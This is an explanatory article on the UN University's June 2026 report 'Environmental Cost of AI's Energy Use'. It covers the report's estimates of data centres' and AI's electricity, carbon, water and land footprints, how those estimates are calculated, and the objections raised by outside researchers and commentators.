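# The UN University report on AI's environmental footprint (June 2026)

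## What the report is and the terms it uses

On 3 June 2026 an institute of the United Nations University published *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a 56-page report on the electricity used for artificial intelligence (AI). The report estimates the greenhouse gas emissions, water use and land use involved in producing that electricity, compares the countries and territories that host the most data centres, and makes recommendations to governments, companies, investors and users. A data centre is a building full of servers that store data and run computing of every kind, including AI. The report's most widely repeated figure was a projection that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, almost 3% of the world total.

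### Who wrote it and who paid for it

The United Nations University Institute for Water, Environment and Health (UNU-INWEH) published the report. An agreement with the Government of Canada established the institute in 1996, and it is based in Richmond Hill, Ontario. Its parent, the United Nations University, is headquartered in Tokyo and does research and postgraduate teaching. It has 13 institutes in 12 countries, according to its *About UNU*.

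The report has six authors: Miriam Aczel, Sanaz Chamanara, Mir Matin, Aria Farsi, Tshilidzi Marwala and Kaveh Madani. The press release, which a UN regional information centre carried as UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), gives the roles of four of them. Aczel, a researcher at the institute, was the lead author. Matin manages the institute's programme on geospatial, climate and infrastructure analysis. Madani directs the institute and led the investigation. Marwala is Rector of the whole university and holds the rank of UN Under-Secretary-General. Madani described the report as "not a case against artificial intelligence" and as a call to use it responsibly.

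News coverage tends to attribute the report to "the UN", which suggests more political backing than it has. The *UNU Charter*, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1973, gives United Nations University autonomy within the UN and academic freedom, including the freedom to choose its subjects and methods. Its governing Council approves the budget and the programme of work, and the Council's 12 appointed members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. These arrangements don't include a vote by member states on publications. The findings are therefore those of the six authors, and member states neither negotiated nor adopted them, as they would a General Assembly resolution.

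The charter also makes the university rely on voluntary contributions from governments, foundations, universities and individuals. UNU-INWEH's main donor is Canada, which hosts the institute and supports it through Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. An earlier round of support was $10 million, according to *McMaster-based UN institute for water and health research receives $10-million funding extension* (2020). The report includes a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily reflect the views of the Canadian government or any other donor. The results on water, at least, are unfavorable to Canada. Aczel and colleagues attribute more than twice the world-average amount of water to a unit of Canadian electricity, because so much of it comes from hydropower.

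### The terms

A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the electricity a 1,000-watt appliance uses in an hour, enough to keep a 10-watt LED bulb lit for 100 hours. A watt-hour (Wh) is a thousandth of that. The electricity used by a single AI request is usually small enough to measure in watt-hours. Aczel and colleagues put a typical AI-generated image at 2.9 Wh, which would light the same bulb for 17 minutes. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million kilowatt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion, the scale statisticians use for countries and industries. Aczel and colleagues assume that a person in Sub-Saharan Africa uses 130 kWh a year at home, so one terawatt-hour would cover a year of home use for about 7.7 million people there.

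An **AI workload** is the computing that a data centre does for AI systems. The same building may stream a film, run an online shop's checkout page and produce a chatbot's answer, but only the chatbot's answer is plainly an AI workload. The line is not always clear, since Netflix, as the report notes, uses machine learning to recommend and compress films. The report estimates that AI workloads took about 93 of the 448 TWh that data centres used in 2025, roughly a fifth. Public discussion of the report loses this distinction most easily, and even the press release's subheading presents the 2030 totals for all data centres as AI's own water and power use.

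**Training** builds a model, and **inference** is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 1.29 GWh over 34 days. Aczel and colleagues assume that a text prompt to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, takes 0.42 Wh, and they estimate that ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, ChatGPT uses as much energy in about 29 hours as it took to train GPT-3. They accordingly attribute 80 to 90% of AI's energy use to inference. Newer models take far more energy to train. OpenAI has not disclosed a figure for GPT-4, so they cite outside estimates of 50 to 70 GWh.

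The **electricity mix** of a place is the share of its electricity that comes from coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower, wind, solar and other sources. The same servers doing the same work have different environmental effects depending on the mix. In Switzerland, which relies on hydropower and nuclear energy, a kilowatt-hour has a footprint of 37 grams of CO2 equivalent (CO2e), which expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. In Indonesia, which burns a lot of coal, the figure is 62% above the world average, or roughly 680 grams.

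Those grams per kilowatt-hour are an example of a **footprint factor**: the carbon, water or land that analysts attribute to one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The report's world-average factors are about 420 grams of CO2e, just under 10 litres of water and about 155 square centimetres of land, the area of a postcard. Multiplying an amount of electricity by a factor gives its footprint. The 2.9 Wh image therefore has a footprint of 1.2 grams of CO2e, 29 millilitres of water (two tablespoons) and less than half a square centimetre of land. The totals for 2030 come from the same calculation, applied to a much larger amount of electricity.

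The three footprints cover only the effects of producing electricity. The **carbon footprint** is the greenhouse gas emitted by generating it. The **land footprint** is the land used, including power plants, reservoirs and the places where companies extract fuel. The **water footprint** is the water used, which can be measured as withdrawal or consumption. **Withdrawal** is all the water taken from a river, lake or aquifer, whether or not it goes back. **Consumption** is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A power station that takes 100 litres from a river to cool its steam and returns 98 has withdrawn 100 litres and consumed two. Aczel and colleagues do not specify which of the two their water footprint counts; they take the factors from earlier studies.

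### What the report measures and what it leaves out

Aczel and colleagues calculate every carbon, water and land total in the report from an amount of electricity, so the totals cover only the footprint of that electricity. At the start of their last chapter, they name the main omissions: the mining of critical minerals, the life of the hardware up to its disposal, and direct cooling in data centres.

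Direct cooling water is the water that operators use on site to carry heat away from servers. The report lists direct cooling among the impacts beyond the footprints it quantifies, although it refers to water "from electricity production and cooling" when it introduces the water footprint. It does cover direct cooling in individual cases, but its totals exclude those figures. Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, has a permit for 5.5 million cubic metres of water a year, and a Microsoft complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres during the drought year of 2021.

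The report spends only a few sentences each on the manufacture of chips and servers and on the mining of lithium, cobalt and rare earths, which it describes as using a lot of energy, water and land. It doesn't calculate a separate footprint for either. It puts electronic waste from AI infrastructure at up to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, but cites no source for this figure and doesn't convert it into a carbon, water or land footprint.

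Using the data centre totals as a measure of AI's environmental footprint therefore leads to errors in both directions, because the totals include a good deal of computing unrelated to AI but leave out the hardware and the on-site water. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell how far these errors offset each other. It is described in its introduction as one of the most comprehensive assessments so far of AI's environmental impacts. That is fair for electricity but generous for AI's impacts as a whole, since its coverage of those is not exhaustive, as stated elsewhere in the report.

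### Where the method comes from

Madani and various co-authors had used this approach before the institute applied it to AI. Obringer, Madani and colleagues applied it to online activity in *The overlooked environmental footprint of increasing Internet use* (2021). Chamanara and Madani's UNU-INWEH report, *The hidden environmental cost of cryptocurrency* (2023), covered the effects of bitcoin mining on climate, water and land. For their world-average factors, Aczel and colleagues cite these two works and four others, published between 2015 and 2023, and Madani is an author of all six. A research group can properly build on its own results, but any mistake in the older factors carries through to the new totals, and an independent check has to use another group's numbers. Aczel and colleagues took the 2030 electricity projection from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025).

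### Which version

The report has circulated under two titles. On the day of publication, the institute's page for Aczel and colleagues was headed *The Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, and some newspapers copied that title, including The Express Tribune in *AI's negative environmental footprint could rival major nations by 2030* (2026). The recommended citation on the page already gave the current title, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, with the same digital identifier the report has now. The institute has since changed the heading to match the citation. The narrower title is more accurate because much of AI's impact lies outside the report's calculation.

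It is harder to tell whether anything else changed. The download link on the page now leads to a file in a folder from October 2026, but the institute has posted no revision notice there, and the new folder alone doesn't prove that the text or figures changed. There is probably no second official copy to compare, because United Nations University's *Publications* directs readers to the institutes' own websites for anything later than April 2026. All figures cited here are from the June text.

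### The claims in dispute

Three of the report's claims have drawn most of the argument. One is the figure of 3% of the world's electricity, which the report applies to all data centres. The headline of Turnbull-McRae (2026), *AI could consume up 3% of world's electricity the UN warns*, attributes all of it to AI.

The report also argues that the burdens and benefits of AI fall on different places. In the press release that UNRIC carried, Matin said that people who live near data centres are not necessarily the ones using the AI that runs there, and called this asymmetry "the issue". The report extends the point to countries that supply minerals or receive electronic waste but have little computing power of their own.

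The report's remaining claim is that governments should bring AI infrastructure into energy planning, water governance and land-use permitting. BusinessGreen's *UN scientists call for responsible AI ecosystem to tackle technology's growing footprint* (2026) led with this demand. Later in June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pressed AI companies to disclose their environmental costs (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN urges AI firms to come clean on their environmental costs*). Within a week of the report's publication, *Gut gemeint, schlecht gerechnet* ("well meant, badly calculated"; Glismann, 2026) reported some researchers' complaint that the institute had offered users tips on changing their behaviour when it should have insisted on the responsibility of the technology companies.

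## The authors' case for counting carbon, water and land together

Aczel and colleagues begin with the physical equipment behind AI. A chatbot user sees only text on a screen, but the answer comes from servers in a data centre, which draw on power stations, reservoirs, mines and gas wells. Madani made this his main point to the press. He said in Democracy Now!'s *New Form of Imperialism* that most people think of AI as something virtual, and that he and his co-authors wanted to remind them that "there's some physics to all of this". He told Borenstein (2026), in the Associated Press story *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers rival most countries*, that AI seems clean because no smoke comes out of a phone, "but somewhere else someone is suffering".

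### Why the authors think carbon is not enough

The source of AI's electricity affects its carbon, water and land footprints differently. A hydropower dam can supply low-carbon electricity, but its reservoir covers land and loses water to evaporation. Grids that rely on fossil fuels emit far more carbon but typically need less water and land per kilowatt-hour. A company can therefore cut the carbon footprint of its AI while raising the other two, even if it uses the same amount of electricity.

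In a press release carried by UNRIC, Aczel said the team was most surprised that the options that looked best for carbon often turned out worse for water or land. She said anyone who judges AI by carbon alone might think that renewables make it clean, when in fact they are "solving one problem while creating other problems", often in places where people had no say.

Because of those places, the authors treat this as a matter of fairness as well as accounting. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, but water that evaporates from a reservoir is lost to one river basin, and a new reservoir takes land from particular people. If a company moves its computing from a coal-heavy grid to one that runs on hydropower, everyone gains from the lower emissions, while the extra demand for water and land falls on people near the dams. Readers of the company's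 carbon figures would see only the gain. Madani told Democracy Now! that each community needs energy sources that suit it. Hydropower might work in Brazil, Canada or Norway, he said, but it is not necessarily the best choice for California or for Iran, where he comes from.

The press release calls AI's environmental cost "systematically mismeasured", on the grounds that most assessments look at the carbon emitted in training large models. The authors object to leaving out inference as well as to leaving out water and land. The press release slightly overstates how new their approach is, because *How hungry is AI?* (Jegham and colleagues, 2025) had already estimated energy, water and carbon for inference. Aczel and colleagues cite that paper. The UNU-INWEH authors add land and compare the carbon, water and land footprints of the 20 largest data centre hubs.

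### How the calculation works

For any one kind of task, such as answering a text prompt, the authors multiply three numbers:

*footprint = energy per task × number of tasks × footprint factor of the grid*

The energy per task depends on the model and on what the user asks it to produce, and the number of tasks depends on how often people use the model. Each footprint is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks and by a factor, and only the factor differs between carbon, water and land.

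For data centres as a whole there is no full count of tasks, so an estimate of total electricity takes the place of the first two numbers:

*footprint = total electricity × world-average footprint factor*

Anyone can recover the factors by running this backwards. The authors estimate that data centres used 448 TWh in 2025, which is 448 billion kilowatt-hours. Dividing each of their 2025 totals by that number gives:

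- **Carbon:** 189 million tonnes is 189 billion kilograms. Divided by 448 billion kWh, that is 0.42 kg of CO2e per kWh.
- **Water:** 4.5 trillion litres divided by 448 billion kWh is 10 litres per kWh.
- **Land:** 6,900 square kilometres is 69 trillion square centimetres. Divided by 448 billion kWh, that is 154 square centimetres per kWh.

The totals for 2030 give almost exactly the same factors, which means the authors assume that an average kilowatt-hour in 2030 will have the same footprint as one today. If the world's electricity becomes cleaner by then, the carbon total for 2030 will be too high, even if the electricity projection is right.

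For a single AI-generated image, 0.0029 kWh multiplied by 0.42 kg per kWh gives 1.22 grams of CO2e. The report's figures of 28.6 millilitres of water and 0.45 square centimetres of land imply factors of 9.86 litres and 155 square centimetres per kWh. These differ slightly from the factors recovered above because of rounding. Using 9.86 litres would make the 2025 water total 4.4 trillion litres instead of 4.5 trillion. That difference of about 2% is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

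Emissions of grams per task add up to tonnes across many tasks. Aczel and colleagues assume that people generate 300 million images a day. At 2.9 Wh each, these would use about 318 GWh a year, with a footprint of about 134,000 tonnes of CO2e, 3 billion litres of water and nearly 4.8 square kilometres of land. On the same basis, a year of ChatGPT prompts would use 383 GWh and emit about 160,000 tonnes of CO2e.

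These are large numbers for single activities, but they are very small next to the authors' estimate for AI as a whole. ChatGPT's prompts make up about 0.4% of the 93 TWh that the authors attribute to AI workloads in 2025, and the images about 0.3%. The rest would have to come from training, video, and the AI inside search engines and other services, but the report gives no breakdown. The examples help explain why some uses of AI have a larger footprint than others, but they can't confirm the total, which is based on outside estimates of data centres' electricity use and AI's share of it.

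### What changes with location

The same image's footprint depends on the grid that powers it. At the Swiss carbon factor of 37 grams per kWh, its carbon footprint is 0.11 grams of CO2e, less than a tenth of the world-average figure. But the authors put the water factor of Swiss electricity at more than double the world average, which raises the image's water footprint from 28.6 millilitres to roughly 60 or more. Switzerland is an easy choice on carbon alone, but a planner who also saw the water figure would at least want to know which rivers and reservoirs the electricity depends on.

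Some grids have no conflict between carbon, water and land when measured against the world average. Aczel and colleagues put the United States, which has nearly half of the world's data centres, below average on all three. This is a problem for their headline totals, because they apply one world-average factor to data centres everywhere while arguing that location does much to determine the footprint.

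The institute handled location differently in its earlier work on bitcoin. In *The Hidden Environmental Cost of Cryptocurrency* (2023), Chamanara and Madani multiplied the electricity that miners used in each country by that country's own factors. They could draw on a peer-reviewed study in *Earth's Future*, according to AGU's *Bitcoin mining has "very worrying" impacts on land and water*. Patchy disclosure may partly explain the different approach, since Aczel and Madani told the Associated Press that many companies are not open about what their data centres consume, or even where they are and how big they are. A total weighted by country could well be lower than the published one, at least for water and land, because so many data centres are in the United States. How much lower is uncertain, because the number of buildings is only a rough guide to how much electricity they use.

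### The totals and the comparisons

The authors' main results are below, with AI workloads shown separately.

| | All data centres, 2025 | All data centres, 2030 | AI workloads, 2025 | AI workloads, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh | 93 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Carbon (CO2e) | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes | 40 million tonnes | 158 million tonnes |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | 0.9 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |
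| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | 1,400 km² | 5,700 km² |

The footprints of all data centres roughly double because their electricity use roughly doubles while the footprints per unit of electricity stay fixed. AI's footprints quadruple because the authors also expect its share of data centre electricity to grow from about 20% to 40%. By these projections, AI accounts for 285 of the 497 TWh of growth in electricity use, or 57%.

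Few people can picture a terawatt-hour, so the authors compare the totals with those of countries. If data centres were a country, they would have ranked 11th in electricity use in 2025, between France with 468 TWh and Saudi Arabia with 422 TWh. The 945 TWh projected for 2030 would rank sixth. "We're seeing scales comparable to nations," Madani told Borenstein. AFP's *UN urges AI firms to reveal environmental footprint* (2026) compares the 399 million tonnes of emissions projected for 2030 with the UK's net emissions of 367 million tonnes in 2025.

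These comparisons show that data centres have become too large for energy planners to treat as a minor item. They are less useful for judging whether the electricity is put to good use, since data centres serve users all over the world and any global industry looks big beside one country. *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (Chua, 2026) opened with the press release's first comparison, that by 2030 data centres will use nearly three times as much electricity as Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria combined. The authors' other figures imply that those three countries use about 315 TWh now, a third of the 945 TWh forecast for data centres in 2030. The comparison is therefore between a 2030 forecast and roughly present-day consumption, and the ratio will be smaller if the three countries use more electricity by 2030, as growing economies usually do.

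Aczel and colleagues use household comparisons so that readers will weigh the resources behind long chatbot answers and AI-generated videos against the needs of people who still lack reliable power or clean water. They take 20 litres a day, or 7,300 litres a year, as the minimum a person needs at home. A total of 9.3 trillion litres would meet that need for about 1.3 billion people, the population of Sub-Saharan Africa, for a year. The electricity comparison uses 130 kWh per person per year, and at that rate 945 TWh would supply the region's homes for about five and a half years.

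The comparison gives a sense of scale and shows inequality effectively, but both of its baselines are very low, which makes the number of people very high. At 100 litres a day, the same water would serve about 255 million people instead of 1.3 billion. The comparison also does not measure how much AI takes from African households. Using less AI would not deliver the water to anyone in the region, because most of it evaporates from reservoirs or passes through power stations on other continents.

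### Why the authors call it urgent

Timing is a large part of the authors' case. They argue that when a technology spreads this fast, its side effects build up quietly and become harder and less fair to correct once investments and dependencies are in place. A company can install more efficient servers in an existing data centre, but it can't easily move the building to another grid or river basin. Countries without advanced computing of their own also come to depend on foreign providers who set the price and terms of access. In the press release, Madani said there was "a narrow window" for getting this right, and the authors want governments to plan for AI's energy, water and land use before it closes.

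Rising demand can also keep old power stations open. The authors cite Clover Power Station, a coal-fired plant in Virginia whose owners have put off its retirement until 2045 as data centres push up electricity demand. For the same reason, Madani is sceptical of companies that advertise renewable power. He told Borenstein that when data centres take the clean electricity, other users are left with dirtier sources. That objection is fair where the supply of renewables is fixed, but weaker where a company pays for a new wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

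Madani does not expect the pressure to ease by itself. In *Is it really necessary to generate another image?*, Pare (2026) asked him how likely the projections were to come true, given fears that AI is a bubble. He called them "probably very conservative", because private investors keep pushing for growth and governments see data centres as a matter of security and sovereignty. He also said that it is very hard to estimate exactly how much energy AI uses now, so his confidence about 2030 rests more on his reading of the incentives than on measurement.

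The authors' other reason for urgency is the lack of measurement. Only a few developers publish enough about a model for outsiders to estimate its footprint. Madani told AFP that the findings were "probably just the tip of the iceberg" and that providers must release the missing information. Poor disclosure supports the demand for more of it, but it doesn't show whether the present estimates are too low or too high.

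Madani has been careful to present all this as advice to the industry, not opposition to it. He compared AI to a knife, which a surgeon can use to save a life and a murderer can use to take one. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) quotes him describing Guterres's 23 June call for disclosure as "a golden chance" for companies to correct false impressions spread by disinformation campaigns against AI.

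Fengqi You, an energy engineer at Cornell University who took no part in the work, told Borenstein that the report mattered both for its striking numbers and for the UN's credibility and authority. He valued it because a UN institution had put carbon, water, land, life-cycle impacts and environmental justice "into one frame", in a field where companies disclose little. He added that the public should be "concerned, but not panicked". His praise for the frame holds up even if some of the totals need correcting, because the footprints of different power sources would still differ. It applies less well to life-cycle impacts, which the report describes but does not calculate, and the credibility he mentions is that of one research institute.

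## What the report's critics argue

Some outside experts had few objections to the report. Verónica Bolón-Canedo, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, called it "a solid piece of work" in Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI*. Those who did object had different reasons. Some researchers worry about AI's footprint and think the report measures it badly. Others think the footprint is real but small, or justified by what AI provides. Still others think the authors ask too little of technology companies.

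### Doubts about the figures

The Science Media Center Germany, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked eight researchers to assess the report and released their statements on 3 June, the day of publication. According to Glismann, who quoted five of them, the researchers saw the report as a helpful introduction to an important topic but found it superficial and its methods hard to follow. David Kappel of Bielefeld University said that reliable figures on AI's use of resources are very important now, but that the report doesn't supply them because it is hard to follow in places, relies on old data and leaves out context.

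As one critic says, the report's numbers are hard to follow. Aczel and colleagues cite a table of Sub-Saharan Africa's population for the statement that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, and they give no separate reference for the 2025 total of 448 TWh. They write in the summary that one demanding AI video uses as much electricity as 200,000 spam classifications, but in the chapter on everyday use they write "tens of thousands". Their own per-task figures give about 207,000. These slips don't change the main totals, but they make the report harder to check.

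Wolfgang Maaß, who heads a research division at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, was less critical. In Saarland University's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Maaß Analyzes UN Report on the Environmental Footprint* (2026), he called the figures "plausible in terms of their magnitude, but difficult to reproduce methodologically". A projection by the Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, supports his first point. It expects data centres to emit 355 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2030, according to a release on the science news service idw. Aczel and colleagues' figure of 399 million tonnes is 12% higher, which is close for a projection of this kind, and unlike the Öko-Institut, they did not allow for growth in renewable power. The method is hard to reproduce because Aczel and colleagues don't explain how they combined six earlier works to get their footprint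 factors.

The complaint about old data is fair for some figures but not others. The projection for 2030 dates from 2025, and the estimate of AI's share comes from a November 2025 release by the research firm Gartner. However, the electricity mix that Kappel gave as an example dates from 2015, and the figure of 0.3 Wh for an ordinary web search comes from a 2009 Google blog post. The report multiplies that search figure by ten to imagine every search using AI, then cites recent analyses that put a typical language model query at 0.05 to 0.3 Wh, no more than the old search figure. Milton's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns* still reported as a finding that searching with AI uses around ten times as much electricity.

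The German researchers largely used "context" to mean comparisons with other sectors. Thorsten Wagener, a hydrologist at the University of Potsdam, would have compared data centres with local industrial water users instead of households in Africa. He and two other hydrologists also criticised how the report handles water data. Jens Gröger of the Öko-Institut objected to scaling up single case studies to billions of prompts, but he accepted the projected doubling of emissions because it is based on data from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The critics therefore doubt the water figures and the footprints of single tasks more than the electricity figures.

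Two other experts questioned the projections' assumptions. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center told Science Media Centre Spain that the figures depend on AI's future share of data centre electricity, efficiency gains and regional electricity mixes, and that readers should not take them as "absolute truths". The report does include the caveat "if current trends hold", but it gives one number for 2030 and no range. In Science Media Centre's *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030*, Albert Bifet of the University of Waikato pointed out that the report never mentions AI agents. An agent calls a language model repeatedly as it works through a task, so one request can take far more computing than a single chatbot answer. Bifet thought agents could multiply the load on data centres, or reduce it if they ran on people's own devices. If these researchers' concerns are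 right, the report's totals could be either too low or too high.

### A real footprint, but a modest one

Maaß also thinks the alarm is overdone. He said that the energy use of AI data centres "is real and growing, but it is not currently the dominant climate issue". Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University made a similar point to Milton, listing fossil fuel emissions, land degradation, industrial agriculture and global supply chains as far greater risks. Her list overlaps with AI's footprint, since much of the electricity AI uses comes from fossil fuels, but the ranking is hard to dispute.

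The world emits about 38 billion tonnes of energy-related carbon dioxide a year. The 189 million tonnes that Aczel and colleagues attribute to all data centres in 2025 is about 0.5% of that, and the 40 million tonnes they attribute to AI is about 0.1%. Their 2030 projections for data centres and AI would be about 1% and 0.4% of today's emissions. Newer research tends to be presented with a comparison to a country's emissions. For example, the headline of Euronews' *Harvard-Studie* (2026) compares the emissions of AI data centres in the United States with Denmark's. Denmark emits only about a thousandth of the world's carbon dioxide, although the comparison makes the amount sound large.

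Data centres account for a larger share of the world's electricity demand than of its emissions. They used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and are projected to use almost 3% in 2030, with AI alone accounting for a little over 1%. INSM's *Umweltbundesamt* summarises a German Environment Agency study with a similar result of about 1% by 2028, or some 300 TWh.

Growth in electricity demand matters more to anyone planning power stations than data centres' present share, and the report's percentages allow a rough estimate of how much of that growth data centres will cause. If the 415 TWh they used in 2024 was 1.5% of the world's electricity, the total was about 27,700 TWh. If 945 TWh is 2.9% in 2030, the total will be about 32,600 TWh. Data centres would add 530 TWh of that 4,900 TWh increase, or 11%. Because "almost 3%" is rounded, their share of the increase could be anywhere from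 about 9% to 14%. The IEA expects industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles each to add more demand than data centres by 2030.

Maaß is right about the world as a whole, at least for now, but his case is weaker for particular places. Data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015, and they used more than all of the country's urban households. *Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Greenpeace by Gröger and Behrens (2025), cites an IEA projection that data centres in the United States could use more electricity by 2030 than the cement, chemical and steel industries combined. The global share of 3% is of little use to a grid operator in Dublin or Virginia.

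Walayat Hussain, also of the Australian Catholic University, made the narrower objection that it is "not scientifically accurate" to blame AI alone for the burden of digital infrastructure, because streaming, online shopping and cloud storage used a lot of electricity and water before generative AI became widespread. Aczel and colleagues draw the same distinction, so his criticism applies better to the coverage, including Milton's article, which quotes him and describes all 945 TWh as AI-related.

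Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that ChatGPT's 383 GWh a year is less than a tenth of what either Huntly or Manapouri, two large New Zealand power stations, produces. He took AI's projected demand in 2030, which he put at 374 TWh, more seriously. Meeting it would require about 45,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, he said, or about 15% of the solar capacity China installed last year.

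Speidel's comparison with China makes the task look too easy. A 45,000-megawatt plant generates 374 TWh a year only if it runs almost without a break, and solar farms typically average 15 to 20% of their rated capacity. Solar would therefore need 210,000 to 285,000 megawatts of capacity to supply that much, which on Speidel's figures is most of what China installed. The world could still build that by 2030.

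### Whether the benefits outweigh the costs

Another defence of AI is that its benefits justify its footprint, whatever its size. Caleb Max, president of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a US industry body, told Borenstein that AI helps people live longer, work more efficiently and produce more food. He called its "energy return on investment" transformative and "more than worth it", but gave no figure for that return. Josh Levi of the Data Center Coalition, which represents data centre operators, said the industry takes its environmental impact seriously and promised responsible growth. He didn't argue that the footprint was small or justified.

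Nirmal Nair, an electrical engineer at the University of Auckland, wants New Zealand to go ahead with AI data centres so that it doesn't become isolated and can provide AI services and skills to Pacific countries. He disclosed that he advises an AI start-up in the power sector. He also inferred from New Zealand's absence from the report that many of the risks it describes may not be relevant there yet, but the country is missing only because it isn't one of the 20 largest hubs. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato saw the same absence as a reason for care, because New Zealand has only three hyperscale (very large) data centres and companies plan more.

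Max's criticism of the accounting has merit. Aczel and colleagues mention that AI can improve climate models, power grids and water management, but they don't quantify these benefits, so the report can't show whether AI does more environmental harm than good. Speidel suggested that AI could speed up the development of better solar cells, batteries and wind turbines, perhaps enough to compensate for its own emissions.

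The UN University report projects that AI's carbon emissions will be 158 million tonnes in 2030. AI would offset them with a fairly small cut in the world's energy-related emissions, about 0.4%. The IEA's *Energy and AI* estimates that existing AI applications could reduce energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport, buildings and the power sector. That estimate depends mostly on wide adoption, which the agency warned nothing at present guarantees. It also warned that rebound effects could cancel part of the saving.

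AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, rejects this line of argument. According to Glismann (2026), in *Big-Tech erklärt das Problem zur Lösung* ("Big Tech declares the problem the solution"), the organisation concluded that the evidence for AI's climate benefits is weak while the evidence of harm is clear. AlgorithmWatch also accuses companies of blending different technologies and leaving out energy-intensive generative AI. This is a strong objection to Max's claim. Software that tunes a factory's heating or forecasts wind power can be quite small, and its savings are not a reason to generate 300 million images a day. To justify the growth in data centres, the industry would have to show savings from the kinds of AI that cause that growth.

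Carbon savings also don't offset every impact the report counts. If an AI system makes a steelworks in one country more efficient, the steelworks emits less carbon, but this doesn't replace the water that a data centre elsewhere takes from its river basin.

### The charge that companies get off lightly

Jens Gröger coordinates research on sustainable digital infrastructure at the Öko-Institut, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Jens Gröger*. He said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft profit most from the AI boom, but that the report neither names them nor proposes ways to limit their power and hold them to account. Instead, he said, it gives software developers and consumers tips on reducing their own footprints.

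Taken literally, much of this criticism is wrong. Aczel and colleagues discuss Google's water permit in Arizona, Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands and the energy Meta used to train a model. Of the four companies, only Amazon is not mentioned. The recommendations also go well beyond tips. Aczel and colleagues write that developers and providers "should carry direct responsibility for model design, deployment, and disclosure" and should make low-energy settings the default. They also recommend that data centre operators assess the cumulative impact of their sites and put safeguards in place for communities, that investors treat carbon, water and land footprints as material risks, and that governments make disclosure mandatory.

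But Gröger's objection about accountability stands, because the recommendations name no company and contain little that would force one to act. The report proposes no tax, fine or legal limit on total electricity use, and nothing on market power. It suggests "resource budgets", such as caps on computing time or kilowatt-hours, but mostly for organisations to adopt voluntarily. Stanciuc noted that the report stops short of hard caps and leaves the difficult politics of enforcement to governments.

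The authors' publicity helps explain why he came away thinking of tips. Madani told Borenstein that people could cut AI's energy use by being brief, and that an extra "please" can make "a huge difference". The report's worked example doesn't support an effect that large. A concise mode that shortened ChatGPT's common interactions by about 30% would save 87 to 98 GWh a year, roughly 0.1% of the report's estimate of AI's electricity use in 2025. OpenAI, not the user, decides whether such a mode is the default.

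Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington gave an economic reason to doubt voluntary restraint. He told the Science Media Centre that the report's biggest shortcoming was overlooking how much AI companies depend on growth. Investors have put in vast sums (more than $580 billion in corporate AI investment in 2025, according to the report), and companies can recover the money only by selling ever more AI. They therefore have a strong incentive to make each answer cheaper but very little to reduce the number of answers. The report discusses the rebound effect at length but treats rising use mainly as a result of efficiency, whereas in Knott's account companies would have to pursue growth even if efficiency did not improve.

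As a remedy, he proposed shifting power from the large companies towards local providers and elected governments, including through publicly run language models. He also speculated that AI's largest environmental effect may come through politics, if the algorithms that select social media posts help elect politicians who sideline environmental concerns. That effect would be very hard to measure, and a study of electricity footprints could not detect it.

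Valencia likewise thought that the report didn't adequately address the concentration of decision-making in a few companies, and said that Pope Leo XIV's recent encyclical was more comprehensive. Geoff Webb of Monash University complained to Milton that the report mentions AI's social and economic effects only briefly and leaves them out of its action plan. He is correct, although the report says at the outset that it doesn't aim to cover every risk.

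Not all campaigners share Gröger's disappointment. Greenpeace USA (2026) welcomed the report on the day it appeared as evidence that the world needs governance and accountability for AI, even though Greenpeace in Germany had published Gröger's study a year earlier. Later in June, Guterres did address the companies directly when he called for disclosure and asked them to commit to renewable electricity by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). Gröger could fairly reply that companies can ignore both requests, because the Secretary-General cannot compel them.

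### Where the positions part

The critics disagree less about electricity than the tone of the debate suggests. Gröger accepts the projection for data centres, and Maaß finds the figures plausible in scale. Neither man would have to change his mind if emissions in 2030 were the Öko-Institut's 355 million tonnes instead of 399 million. Better data would resolve Kappel's criticism but do little to settle the disagreement between Maaß and Gröger.

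One disagreement is over what to compare AI's footprint with. AI produces a small share of the world's emissions, but it is one of the largest sources of growth in electricity demand in Ireland and Virginia. The people who have to build power lines or share a river there have good reason to prefer the local comparison.

Another disagreement is over the burden of proof for AI's benefits. Max counts them as already established, while AlgorithmWatch wants separate evidence for each kind of AI. Hussain and Valencia take a middle position by distinguishing uses by their value. Hussain would cut wasteful, energy-intensive applications and protect those that widen access to education and healthcare. Valencia wanted the report to compare medical and scientific uses with the mass production of entertainment. Nobody can compare uses this way properly until companies publish their energy use by type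 of task.

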